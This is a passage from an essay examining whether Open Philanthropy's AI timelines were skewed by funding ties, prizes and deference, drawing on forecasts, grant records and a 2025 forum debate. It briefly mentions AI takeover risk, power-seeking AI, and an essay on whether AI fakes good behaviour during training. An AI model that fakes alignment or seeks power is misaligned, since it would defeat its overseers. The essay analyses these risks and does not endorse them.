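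Overall, groups further from the AI safety community still tended to give later dates, which complicates both charges. Open Philanthropy's date looks too late compared with Oxford's and too early compared with the superforecasters'. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on its risks, which would produce this pattern even if no group influenced another. A real difference in knowledge would also produce it, if the people who followed AI most closely were the first to notice how fast it was improving.

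### A $35 million training run

The tournament also asked about several inputs to Cotra's model, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared with each other and with what happened. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, about 29 times less, despite forecasting two years after her.

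Part of that gap comes from how Hadshar had to set up the comparison. The forecasts are for different years, and Cotra projected that spending would quadruple each year until 2025, which implies about $250 million for 2024. She also thought that the most expensive run would probably be unreleased, and that unreleased runs might cost two to eight times as much as released ones. The tournament's rules counted unreleased models, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their written arguments. If the forecasters forgot about them, their figure should perhaps have been between $70 million and $280 million. When Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she had become less confident that there would be a $1 billion run by 2025.

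With all these allowances, the two forecasts for 2024 nearly match. But no such allowance can justify the superforecasters' later forecasts of $100 million for 2030 and $300 million for 2050. Cotra's assumptions imply about $4.6 billion for 2030 and around $500 billion for 2050. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, exceeding the superforecasters' 2050 figure 25 years early.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent trend measured by Epoch AI |
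|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years after 2025 | 8.4 years | About 9 months |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Computation required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 7.5 months |

The forecasts in this table cover decades, but the measurements cover only a few years, so growth could still slow to the rates that either side predicted. The superforecasters also answered different questions from Cotra's. For example, they had to predict the retail price of a chip, while she allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress were closer to the truth than hers, but covered only image recognition.

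Hadshar then ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, keeping Cotra's estimate of the computation required. The median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected slower growth in spending and, secondarily, a slower fall in the price of computation. The most aggressive inputs gave a date of about 2065, and the most conservative a date after 2100.

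With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, more than nine times the 3.75% they gave when asked directly. They evidently didn't accept the framework, or at least not its estimate of the computation needed. Open Philanthropy had very little influence on this group, whatever its influence on reasoning about timelines in the AI safety community.

### Paid forecasters who disagreed

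Yudkowsky cited the tournament in the 2025 thread as an example of what happens when forecasters know who is paying. He described a grantmaker that hires a group of superforecasters, who give AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The 1% figure is disputed. Another participant looked up the tournament's report and found that 2025 was the superforecasters' fifth-percentile date for Olympiad gold, which implies a chance of at least 5%. That inference is rough, but the difference matters to Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16%. If the superforecasters said 1%, they were far below everyone the funder might have wanted them to agree with, but if they said 5%, they were close to Christiano, which could be due to conformity,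 coincidence or the same honest mistake. Either way, both they and Christiano thought the result very unlikely.

The training-cost forecasts are better evidence. One commenter argued that if superforecasters had shaded their answers toward Open Philanthropy's views, or had been selected for agreeing with it, they should have forecast much higher costs. Forecasters trying to please the funder would probably have looked up Cotra's $1 billion forecast, which had been public since 2020. Yudkowsky replied that they might have sensed that the funder wanted them to disagree in the direction of later dates, but that theory needs evidence about what the funder rewarded. The forecasters' own arguments suggest a simpler explanation. Many estimated current spending and applied a modest multiplier, and some used chip data so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices above present ones.

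Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who had advised Karnofsky in 2016, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. A commenter who had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name concluded that it hadn't funded the forecasts. Steinhardt corrected the commenter, saying that Open Philanthropy had funded them and had probably paid Hypermind directly.

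The forecasts covered two tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. In the first year, AI's scores on both fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in the second year, the MATH score fell within their range but the MMLU score was again far outside it. Hypermind's forecasters did worse overall than Metaculus.

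Hypermind's forecasters gave their second set of answers a month after Steinhardt and Metaculus gave theirs, when Steinhardt's were already public. They could have copied Steinhardt, who had commissioned them and was also one of the funder's advisers, and they would have scored better on MMLU if they had. Steinhardt thought they weren't very good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. He had also consulted some strong forecasters who specialised in AI, and progress surprised them too.

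The errors were more mixed in the Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for in 2019. Prieto, who reviewed the results for Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in other indicators, including computing power and the number of research papers. Some of those indicators were poor measures of AI. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations and have little to do with training AI models.

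It is therefore hard to argue that outside forecasters simply gave Open Philanthropy the numbers it wanted. They disagreed with it by large margins, mostly in a direction that made its AI programme look less urgent. But a forecaster hired for one contest has less to lose by disagreeing than an employee or a grantee whose career depends on the field, so these results don't show whether the people who wrote the timeline reports, or the researchers who relied on the funder's grants, were as independent.

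Funding also connects many of the supposedly separate forecasters. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million, including tens of millions in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year to Metaculus. Its author argues that this money has achieved little, but the spending also means that most well-known forecasting groups have some connection to effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy belongs to.

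### Whom AI safety workers trusted

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke worried that most people who quoted a timeline had never worked one out. Clarke suggested that people might all be treating one another's dates as independent opinions when all the dates came from the same ten or so people. If so, a community could become very confident in a date because many members had repeated it.

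*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey by Clarke and a colleague in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. "Inside view", meaning the respondent's own judgement, and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky followed as a middle group. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

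This survey is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy's forecasts influenced the dates other people gave. Respondents named its employee more often than any other outside authority, and the next group of four included its co-founder and one of its advisers. Deference may have been greater than the answers show. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular authorities themselves deferred to the popular ones, and a commenter pointed out that people like to think they have an inside view. But anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not represent the forums' users, let alone everyone in AI safety. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person.

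The survey also doesn't show that people were still using Cotra's old median of 2050. She had moved it to 2040 two months earlier, so a respondent who deferred to her in October 2022 and had kept up with her views would have given the newer date. Many also deferred to Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky, who expected AI even sooner. Respondents relied much less on Metaculus and on the surveys of AI researchers, even less than Clarke had expected. Clarke approved, because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. But it meant that a community that cared a great deal about timelines relied more on one Open Philanthropy employee than on the largest groups of people anyone had asked.

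## What the records show about prizes, grants and ties to AI companies

It matters what Cotra, Karnofsky and their advisers stood to gain from a particular date, because so many people adopted their dates. The public documents are fairly good for early 2017 and from 2023 on, when journalists became interested. They are sparse for the years in between, when most of the timeline reports came out.

### A board seat at OpenAI

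In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it cared more about the partnership that came with the grant than about the money's direct effect. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in AI risk, and the organisation expected readers to be surprised. One of its reasons for the grant was that work on AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". In that case, it expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only tried to reduce risks. Open Philanthropy also thought it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and took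 this as a reason to get close to a leading laboratory instead of betting on one line of research.

This argument requires only a fair chance of early arrival, such as the 10% in Karnofsky's 2016 post. Open Philanthropy called arrival within 20 years "sooner than expected", which implies that its own central guess was later than 2037. The grant therefore gave the organisation a stake in the forecast's probability of early arrival, but hardly any in its median. If Cotra had estimated a 1% chance by 2036, the grant to OpenAI would have looked foolish. She estimated 15%, and with that figure the case for the grant would be the same whether the median was 2050 or 2070.

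The page ends with a disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied "in large part" on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, and it also discussed the grant with its advisers. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication.

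That is a plain conflict of interest over the grant. It bears less directly on the forecasts, but Amodei had helped Karnofsky reach the 2016 estimate, and both men later took part in the discussions that led to Cotra's report. People who work at a company trying to build transformative AI probably expect it sooner than most, so if these friendships affected the dates, they would have made them earlier.

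The same page also contains some support for the opposite charge. Open Philanthropy wrote that it hoped a close relationship with a leading laboratory would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk, though it didn't connect this hope to any forecast date.

### Disclosure goes private

Since August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy has generally left disclosures of this kind out of its grant write-ups, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of the older ones from its website. It said that its thinking about which information was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, where people had already discussed the relationship in public or where readers needed the disclosure to understand the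 grant.

The privacy argument is reasonable, since a grantmaker's housemate hasn't agreed to become a public figure. But the decision means nobody outside Open Philanthropy can compile a full list of ties for the period when Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list disclosing relevant relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, ranging from telling the other people who approve the grant to taking the investigator off it. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the organisation generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards. An earlier version of the policy, on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025, gives the example of a staff member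 whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

Both versions deal mainly with grants, hiring, purchases, gifts and investments. A forecast researcher's conflict of interest would fall under a general clause about "other conflicts", which staff take to the legal team. Neither version has a separate procedure for research, although a conflict over a forecast that the whole AI programme relies on could affect more money than a conflict over any one grant.

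### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Amodei, his sister and five other OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, which began operating in 2021. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year, according to Fortune (2025). Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 as part of a $124 million round.

That figure comes from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 investigation that brought many of these ties to a general audience. By then Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put all returns from his own investment back into philanthropy.

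Moskovitz and Tuna have since given up the chance to profit personally. They moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to the New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine quotes. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz, who had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that the whole industry should slow down. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

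The largest personal interest on record is in Karnofsky's household. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate from early 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 1.8% of the company. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that stake would be worth about $31 billion, or somewhat less if new investors have since diluted it. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with about $6 billion. Coefficient Giving, the funder in question, is also Transformer's main source of money.

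Several people behind the forecasts have also changed employers. Anthropic had hired Karnofsky by February 2025, and a year later he led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing the risks of its models. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power underlies all of Cotra's anchors, announced his own move there in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Cotra went to METR. According to her staff page there, *Ajeya Cotra*, she led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. While in charge of technical grants, she also sat on the board of a grantee, Redwood Research, according to her page on its site, *Ajeya Cotra*. The funder's current policy discourages such arrangements but doesn't ban them.

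METR has tried to stay financially independent of the companies it tests. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. It is less clear whether METR also avoided Open Philanthropy's money. In one forum discussion, a critic of the funder said that METR and the Alignment Research Center, the organisation METR grew out of, had mostly avoided its money to limit conflicts of interest. Another participant listed METR among the funder's main grantees. If the critic was right, some of the people best placed to judge thought the funder's money could compromise an evaluator.

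### The case that urgency pays

The critics Politico named objected to what Open Philanthropy had funded in Washington. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and it had given $97 million to a think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the concern with catastrophic AI risk "speculative science fiction" that bordered on "fearmongering". He said researchers and companies aligned with the funder were telling lawmakers to be terrified and to trust only them to help. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, thought this message would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and weaker privacy.

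Raji also explained how a company might profit from alarm. Frightened lawmakers could require a licence to develop advanced AI, and only a few large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be able to comply. Levine replied that the rules would burden those companies and spare smaller ones, because the smaller ones build less dangerous systems. Many experts disputed this, according to Politico. But one of Anthropic's founders, Jack Clark, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition doesn't fit a plan to use the funder's network to get licensing.

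Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder, its donors or its grantees "misguided". He said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing the fellows, and both he and the fellowship denied screening them for their beliefs about AI risk. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview.

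Bass (2026), a commentator who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, made the most sweeping version of the charge in a September post on social media. He wrote that Good Ventures holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, that their value rose from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they now make up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures funds AI safety groups and journalism about AI risk. Bass argued that a rise in Anthropic's value therefore provides more money for "AI Doom" messaging, which makes Anthropic's models look powerful and worth regulating. "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem," he wrote. He also argued that people building careers in these groups need the company to survive.

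Some of this is well founded. Moskovitz promised his returns to philanthropy, so the funder's future budget may depend on Anthropic's share price. If Bass's valuation is right, the shares are worth more than everything the organisation gave away between 2014 and mid-2026. But the couple's spokesman has not confirmed that Good Ventures holds them. The argument about journalism is also weaker than it looks. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects for reporters on the Tarbell Center's fellowship, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. But the Tarbell Center, which also publishes Transformer, replied that donors have no say over the articles, and the Examiner found some articles about the benefits of AI.

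None of these critics accused Open Philanthropy of publishing dates that were too early. Venkatasubramanian came closest when he asked how likely the predicted disasters were and how certain anyone could be about them. Politico's critics mostly complained about a focus on *long-term* risk, which suits a forecast of 2050 better than one of 2030. Their complaints support the too-early charge only if one also assumes that a funder that gains from alarm will gain from near dates too, and so will tend to publish them.

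### Which way the ties would pull

That step is plausible, but it doesn't hold for every tie. Shares in an AI company are the clearest example. Near dates might raise their value, because investors pay more for a company that seems close to building something enormously profitable. But near dates combined with warnings of catastrophe might also bring regulation or a forced pause, which would lower it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. She thinks the connection makes the funder too timid, while Bass thinks the same connection makes it too alarmist.

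| Tie | When | Likely pull on the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and advisers working at OpenAI | By March 2017 | Earlier |
| OpenAI grant and board seat | 2017 to 2021 | Earlier for the chance within 20 years, little effect on the median |
| Wish for legitimacy among AI researchers | By March 2017 | Later |
| A growing AI programme and the careers that depend on it | From 2016 | Earlier |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | From 2021 | Either |
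| Karnofsky's marriage to a founder of Anthropic | From 2021, when Anthropic began operating | Either |
| Staff moves to Anthropic and METR | 2025 onwards | None on reports already published |

Anthropic did not exist when Karnofsky made his 2016 estimate or when Cotra released her draft in September 2020. As Levine pointed out to Politico, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant and bought no shares in it. Holdings in AI companies therefore can't explain the 10% estimate or the 2050 median in the way Bass's theory requires. The one financial connection in the other direction was a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led in 2016. It's hard to see how that would have affected a forecast.

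Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts fit poorly with the charge. By then his family had a stake in Anthropic's success and his main donor had invested in the company. A person using forecasts to raise its value would have emphasised the earliest defensible date. Karnofsky gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and in December he wrote that he tended to lean later than Cotra's report alone would justify.

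The later forecasts fit the charge better. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, and Davidson's model later gave 2043, both after Moskovitz's investment. But the incentive was small at the time. Politico put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, and if Bass is right that the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025, they equaled less than 3% of that. Davidson also chose a slow rate of algorithmic progress, an unlikely choice for someone trying to make AI look close.

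Careers and the size of the programme are a more serious worry, because they were present throughout. Carlsmith joined at the beginning of 2019, when Open Philanthropy was setting up a team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, and he later led that team. He recalls an early summary of the hypotheses it was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." All four would justify the AI programme if true. The team was testing these hypotheses and could have rejected any of them, but its members were colleagues of the people whose grants depended on the answer.

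The funder's leaders don't think their case ever depended on advanced AI arriving soon. Alexander Berger, the chief executive since 2023, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original argument concerned "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That agrees with the documents of 2016 and 2017. Berger also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Smith expects Coefficient Giving to become one of the two main channels for donations by newly rich AI employees, which would make that distance harder to keep. An organisation competing for those gifts would have reason to avoid offending the donors, whatever they believe about timelines. This concern applies to future forecasts, since the reports in question were all finished by 2023.

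### Paying people to change its mind

Prizes are evidence of what an organisation is willing to reward. Open Philanthropy's main prize for work on timelines began at another funder, the Future Fund, which was the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the Future Fund published its own estimates and offered large prizes to anyone who could change them. It put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20% and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 10% or 45%. Its estimate for 2100 was 60%, and it offered a prize for lowering it to 30% but none for raising it.

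FTX collapsed that November, which ended the prize. Open Philanthropy (2022) announced that it would hold its own contest and praised the Future Fund's openness to criticism. Open Philanthropy (2023) published the full terms in March 2023, describing the contest as the "spiritual successor" to the cancelled one. It accepted work written since the earlier contest's launch, so that people who had already started an entry might still publish it.

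Entrants could address one of two questions:

- How likely is AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If AGI arrives by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it?

Six prizes totalled $225,000, and the largest was $50,000, a tenth of the Future Fund's offer. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from both its global health and its longtermist teams, and the organisation kept their names secret so that nobody would write to please a particular judge. Two-thirds of the marks were for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about either question, and the rest were for clarifying the concepts involved. An essay could therefore win by making AI seem either nearer or further away than a judge had believed.

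The terms also give rare evidence of what staff believed. Four months after ChatGPT came out, the judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, all lower than Cotra's and Davidson's latest forecasts, which both gave at least 50%. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, and judges from the global health team may have been more sceptical than the staff who worked on AI. It still suggests that the published dates weren't an exaggerated version of what people inside privately thought. For this group at least, the private dates were later.

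In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) named the winners from 135 entries that September. He also announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, whose results he called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

| Prize | Winner | Direction of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Later: financial markets do not expect AGI in the next 30 years |
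| $50,000 | Pope | Less danger: human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | Less danger: AI is very unlikely to fake good behaviour during training by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Estimates a starting probability of an AI takeover from comparable cases |
| $25,000 | Cohen | Less danger: AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
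| $25,000 | Bates | Less danger: allowing properly for uncertainty shrinks the risk |
| $75,000 (separate) | Forecasting Research Institute | Later and less danger, going by its superforecasters |

The essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow was the only one of the six mainly about timing. It argues that if investors expected AI to make them very rich soon, or to kill them, they would see less point in saving, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates to attract money. Because long-term rates were low, it concludes that either investors did not expect transformative AI in the coming decades or the market was badly wrong.

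This list can be read as evidence that Open Philanthropy welcomed disagreement. It paid $300,000, nearly all of it for work suggesting that its AI programme was less urgent than it believed. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that the forecasts were skewed too early, because an organisation that depended on alarm would have no reason to reward and publicise the best arguments against it. Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected.

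The other reading is that the funder preferred one sort of critic. No prize went to an essay arguing mainly that AGI would come sooner than the judges thought, or that it was more dangerous. Five of the six winning essays argue for a more reassuring view. If good entries had been evenly split and the judges had no preference, the chance of five such results in a row would be 1 in 32. Yudkowsky later cited the contest in criticizing Open Philanthropy, and the pattern also fits the charge that its staff found later dates more respectable.

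That calculation holds only if the entries were evenly split, and Schukraft gave no breakdown of the 135 entries. Most people who wanted to challenge a well-known funder of AI safety may have been sceptics. The judges had probably also heard the arguments for alarm many times, so a sceptic was more likely to tell them something new. This explanation works better for essays about danger than for essays about dates. A judge who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2043 had much more room to move up than down, and arguments for a date near 2030 were easy to find by the spring of 2023. An essay that persuaded such a judge of an early date would have scored very well under the contest's rules.

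The organisation's dealings with the Forecasting Research Institute make favouritism toward later dates look a little less likely as a motive. Schukraft disclosed that Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the institute's tournament, so the forecasters had little reason to guess what this funder wanted to hear. The tournament ended in October 2022, and two months later Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. That was 28 times the tournament's prize money, and it was meant to support research into forecasting, whatever the results. The grant shows that giving later dates than Open Philanthropy's did not rule out getting its money. The published record has no comparable evidence of how it treated people whose dates were much earlier than its own.

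## What insiders say about pressure and deference

Yudkowsky says he knows how Open Philanthropy treated people who expected AI much sooner than it did, because he was one of them. The published record doesn't show how they were treated. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on AI risk long before Open Philanthropy existed and later sought its grants.

On 20 December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on two forums. He explained that he had often criticised effective altruism's record in private and felt guilty that the other side had had no chance to answer. So he set out the belief behind his criticism and asked people with inside knowledge to prove it wrong.

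### The accusation and its terms

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford were wrong to put the median date for AGI 30 or more years away and the chance that AI would ruin humanity at 10% or less. He wrote that these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that the organisation promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His example for dates was Cotra's 2020 report. He also recalled that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with her median, they mostly expected AI later. Karnofsky's published 50% date of 2060 supports that recollection.

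Yudkowsky's example for danger was Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. He accused Carlsmith of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", which means splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a small one. If a catastrophe requires six steps and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. At 80% a step, it is 26%. Setting each probability a little too low therefore makes the total much too low, and the list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

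The post's most specific allegation is Yudkowsky's recollection that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, and that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. By his account, applicants were therefore expected to address those premises. If that is accurate, the 2050 median was the organisation's view and not just one researcher's. But he didn't say who told him or when.

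He would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of danger controlled a substantial amount of grant money, or that Open Philanthropy put its reputation and publicity behind such views. He would not be persuaded by evidence that staff could disagree in conversation, that the organisation invited dissenters to talks and parties, or that mid-level employees wrote forum posts.

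He also gave Open Philanthropy no credit for conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared the funder to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. Just as a few people start listening to calls for the lifeboats, this passenger announces that the ship has a 10% chance of going down as early as next week.

The cut-off at ChatGPT follows from his theory of what went wrong. He thought Open Philanthropy had arrived at whatever opinions were best received overall by the people it cared about. After ChatGPT, expecting AI within 30 years no longer hurt anyone's reputation, so opinions from that period can't be used to test the theory.

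His terms are mostly reasonable, because an organisation can let its staff argue and then ignore them. The rule about forum posts is harder to defend. Cotra's 2020 report was a draft that an employee posted on LessWrong, with a warning against treating it as the organisation's view. Yudkowsky counted that post as Open Philanthropy's position, but his rule excludes her August 2022 post, which moved the median to 2040. He could answer that the first report became the organisation's position in practice once Karnofsky based his popular essays partly on it.

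### Whether the median steered the money

A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed in a reply that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% chance of ruin were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. The researcher claimed some knowledge beyond the public documents, but didn't recall the organisation trying to promote those beliefs, and doubted that they had much effect on its grants for technical research.

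A funder can think that AI is probably 30 years away and still spend most of its money preparing for AI in 10 years. The forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gives several reasons to do this. Plans for the near future are easier to make because less will have changed by then, AI that arrives early is more dangerous, people think more practically about events that are close, and few others are likely to be preparing for an early arrival.

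Suppose AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, as Cotra estimated in 2020, and a grant does six times as much good if AI arrives by then. The early case contributes 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 to the grant's expected value and the later case contributes 0.85, so slightly more than half the expected value comes from a case the funder considers unlikely.

The commenter Buck used this reasoning to contradict Yudkowsky. He estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than Yudkowsky's two figures, and said that many of the staff privately held such views. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which based the programme's high priority on a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He argued that the organisation would have made very different grants if it had simply assumed that AI was more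 than 30 years away and not very dangerous.

Yudkowsky didn't really dispute this. He replied that Open Philanthropy should be judged against what would have happened without it, and that its influence after ChatGPT had been strongly harmful. He argued that a funder that says AI is probably distant and survivable, but pays for some papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. Buck called this a poor model of what the staff had thought and asked whether his claims had been relevant to the question at all.

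They were relevant, since Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money. The documents are also better evidence for Buck's account than his memory alone. Open Philanthropy justified its 2016 priorities and its 2017 grant to OpenAI by the possibility of early AI, years before anyone had a reason to rewrite the history. So Yudkowsky's claim that a 30-year median controlled the funding is wrong as he stated it.

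A shorter median could still have changed the grants. If the chance of AI by 2036 had been 40% instead of 15%, the early case in the example above would have accounted for 80% of the value instead of about half, which would have been a reason to spend faster. The median also affected people who weren't making grants, such as a student choosing between a long degree and starting work right away.

### Karnofsky restates his odds

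Karnofsky replied with the probabilities he had published in 2021, which he said also described his views for several years before that. He had given his own estimates and a range that he could understand someone else holding.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate in 2021 | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | Up to 40% or 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
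| 2100 | Two in three | One in three, or 80% to 90% |

By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2031. He allowed that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been, but he knew of very few people who had contradicted him at the time with equally specific figures that now look better. He thought Yudkowsky's public hints of short timelines had been vague, but he credited Kokotajlo with having been "more correct" in an earlier exchange between them.

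Karnofsky's main defence was that a good decision doesn't require a good forecast. A trader can know whether to buy a stock, and how to hedge against unwanted risks, without working out the full range of prices it might reach. While he oversaw the AI work between 2016 and 2022, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that deferring to the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some measured success by the amount of money given out.

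This answers the charge about grants well, though it depends partly on his judgement that the policy work was worth funding. It answers the charge about publicity less well, because Karnofsky published his probabilities to get people outside Open Philanthropy to take the subject seriously, and those people saw a 50% date of 2060 but not his private planning for three years.

His comment also differs slightly from what he wrote in 2021. He said a "10-50% chance" of AGI by 2036 had felt like plenty to justify urgent action. In 2021 he had committed only to the 10%, and 50% was the highest figure he could imagine a reasonable person holding. The new phrasing makes his old position sound more open to an early date than it was.

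On danger, the thread contains a direct counterexample to Yudkowsky's account. Karnofsky, who had overseen the AI programme, wrote publicly in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over. He meant anyone who put the odds "under 10% or over 90%", which ruled out estimates like Carlsmith's 5%. He confirmed in the thread that this had been his view for most of the relevant period.

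Yudkowsky didn't consider the statement helpful, for the same reason as the remark about the ship. Another commenter found the lower limit useful and the upper one odd, then accepted the statement as decent evidence once its date was clear. It is decent evidence about danger, but nobody produced a comparable statement about dates, in which one of the organisation's leaders said before ChatGPT that AI would probably arrive in less than 30 years.

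### MIRI and the academics

The best evidence in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy wanted to look respectable concerns its grants rather than its forecasts. One commenter had heard that when Open Philanthropy's staff asked academics about making grants in AI, all of them dismissed MIRI as cranks. According to this story, the staff concluded that associating with MIRI would harm their credibility. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI described a range of possible amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that Open Philanthropy chose the lowest because of the signal it would send.

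The story is hearsay, but the write-up dates from the time. If the commenter described it fairly, Open Philanthropy once gave MIRI, a group with unusually alarming views, up to $1 million less than it might have, partly because of how the grant would look. Buck objected, correctly, that a funder can want people to take a group more seriously without wanting to be seen as its champion, and Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI millions of dollars. Still, if Open Philanthropy considered appearances when deciding the size of a grant, it may well have considered them when discussing AI timelines.

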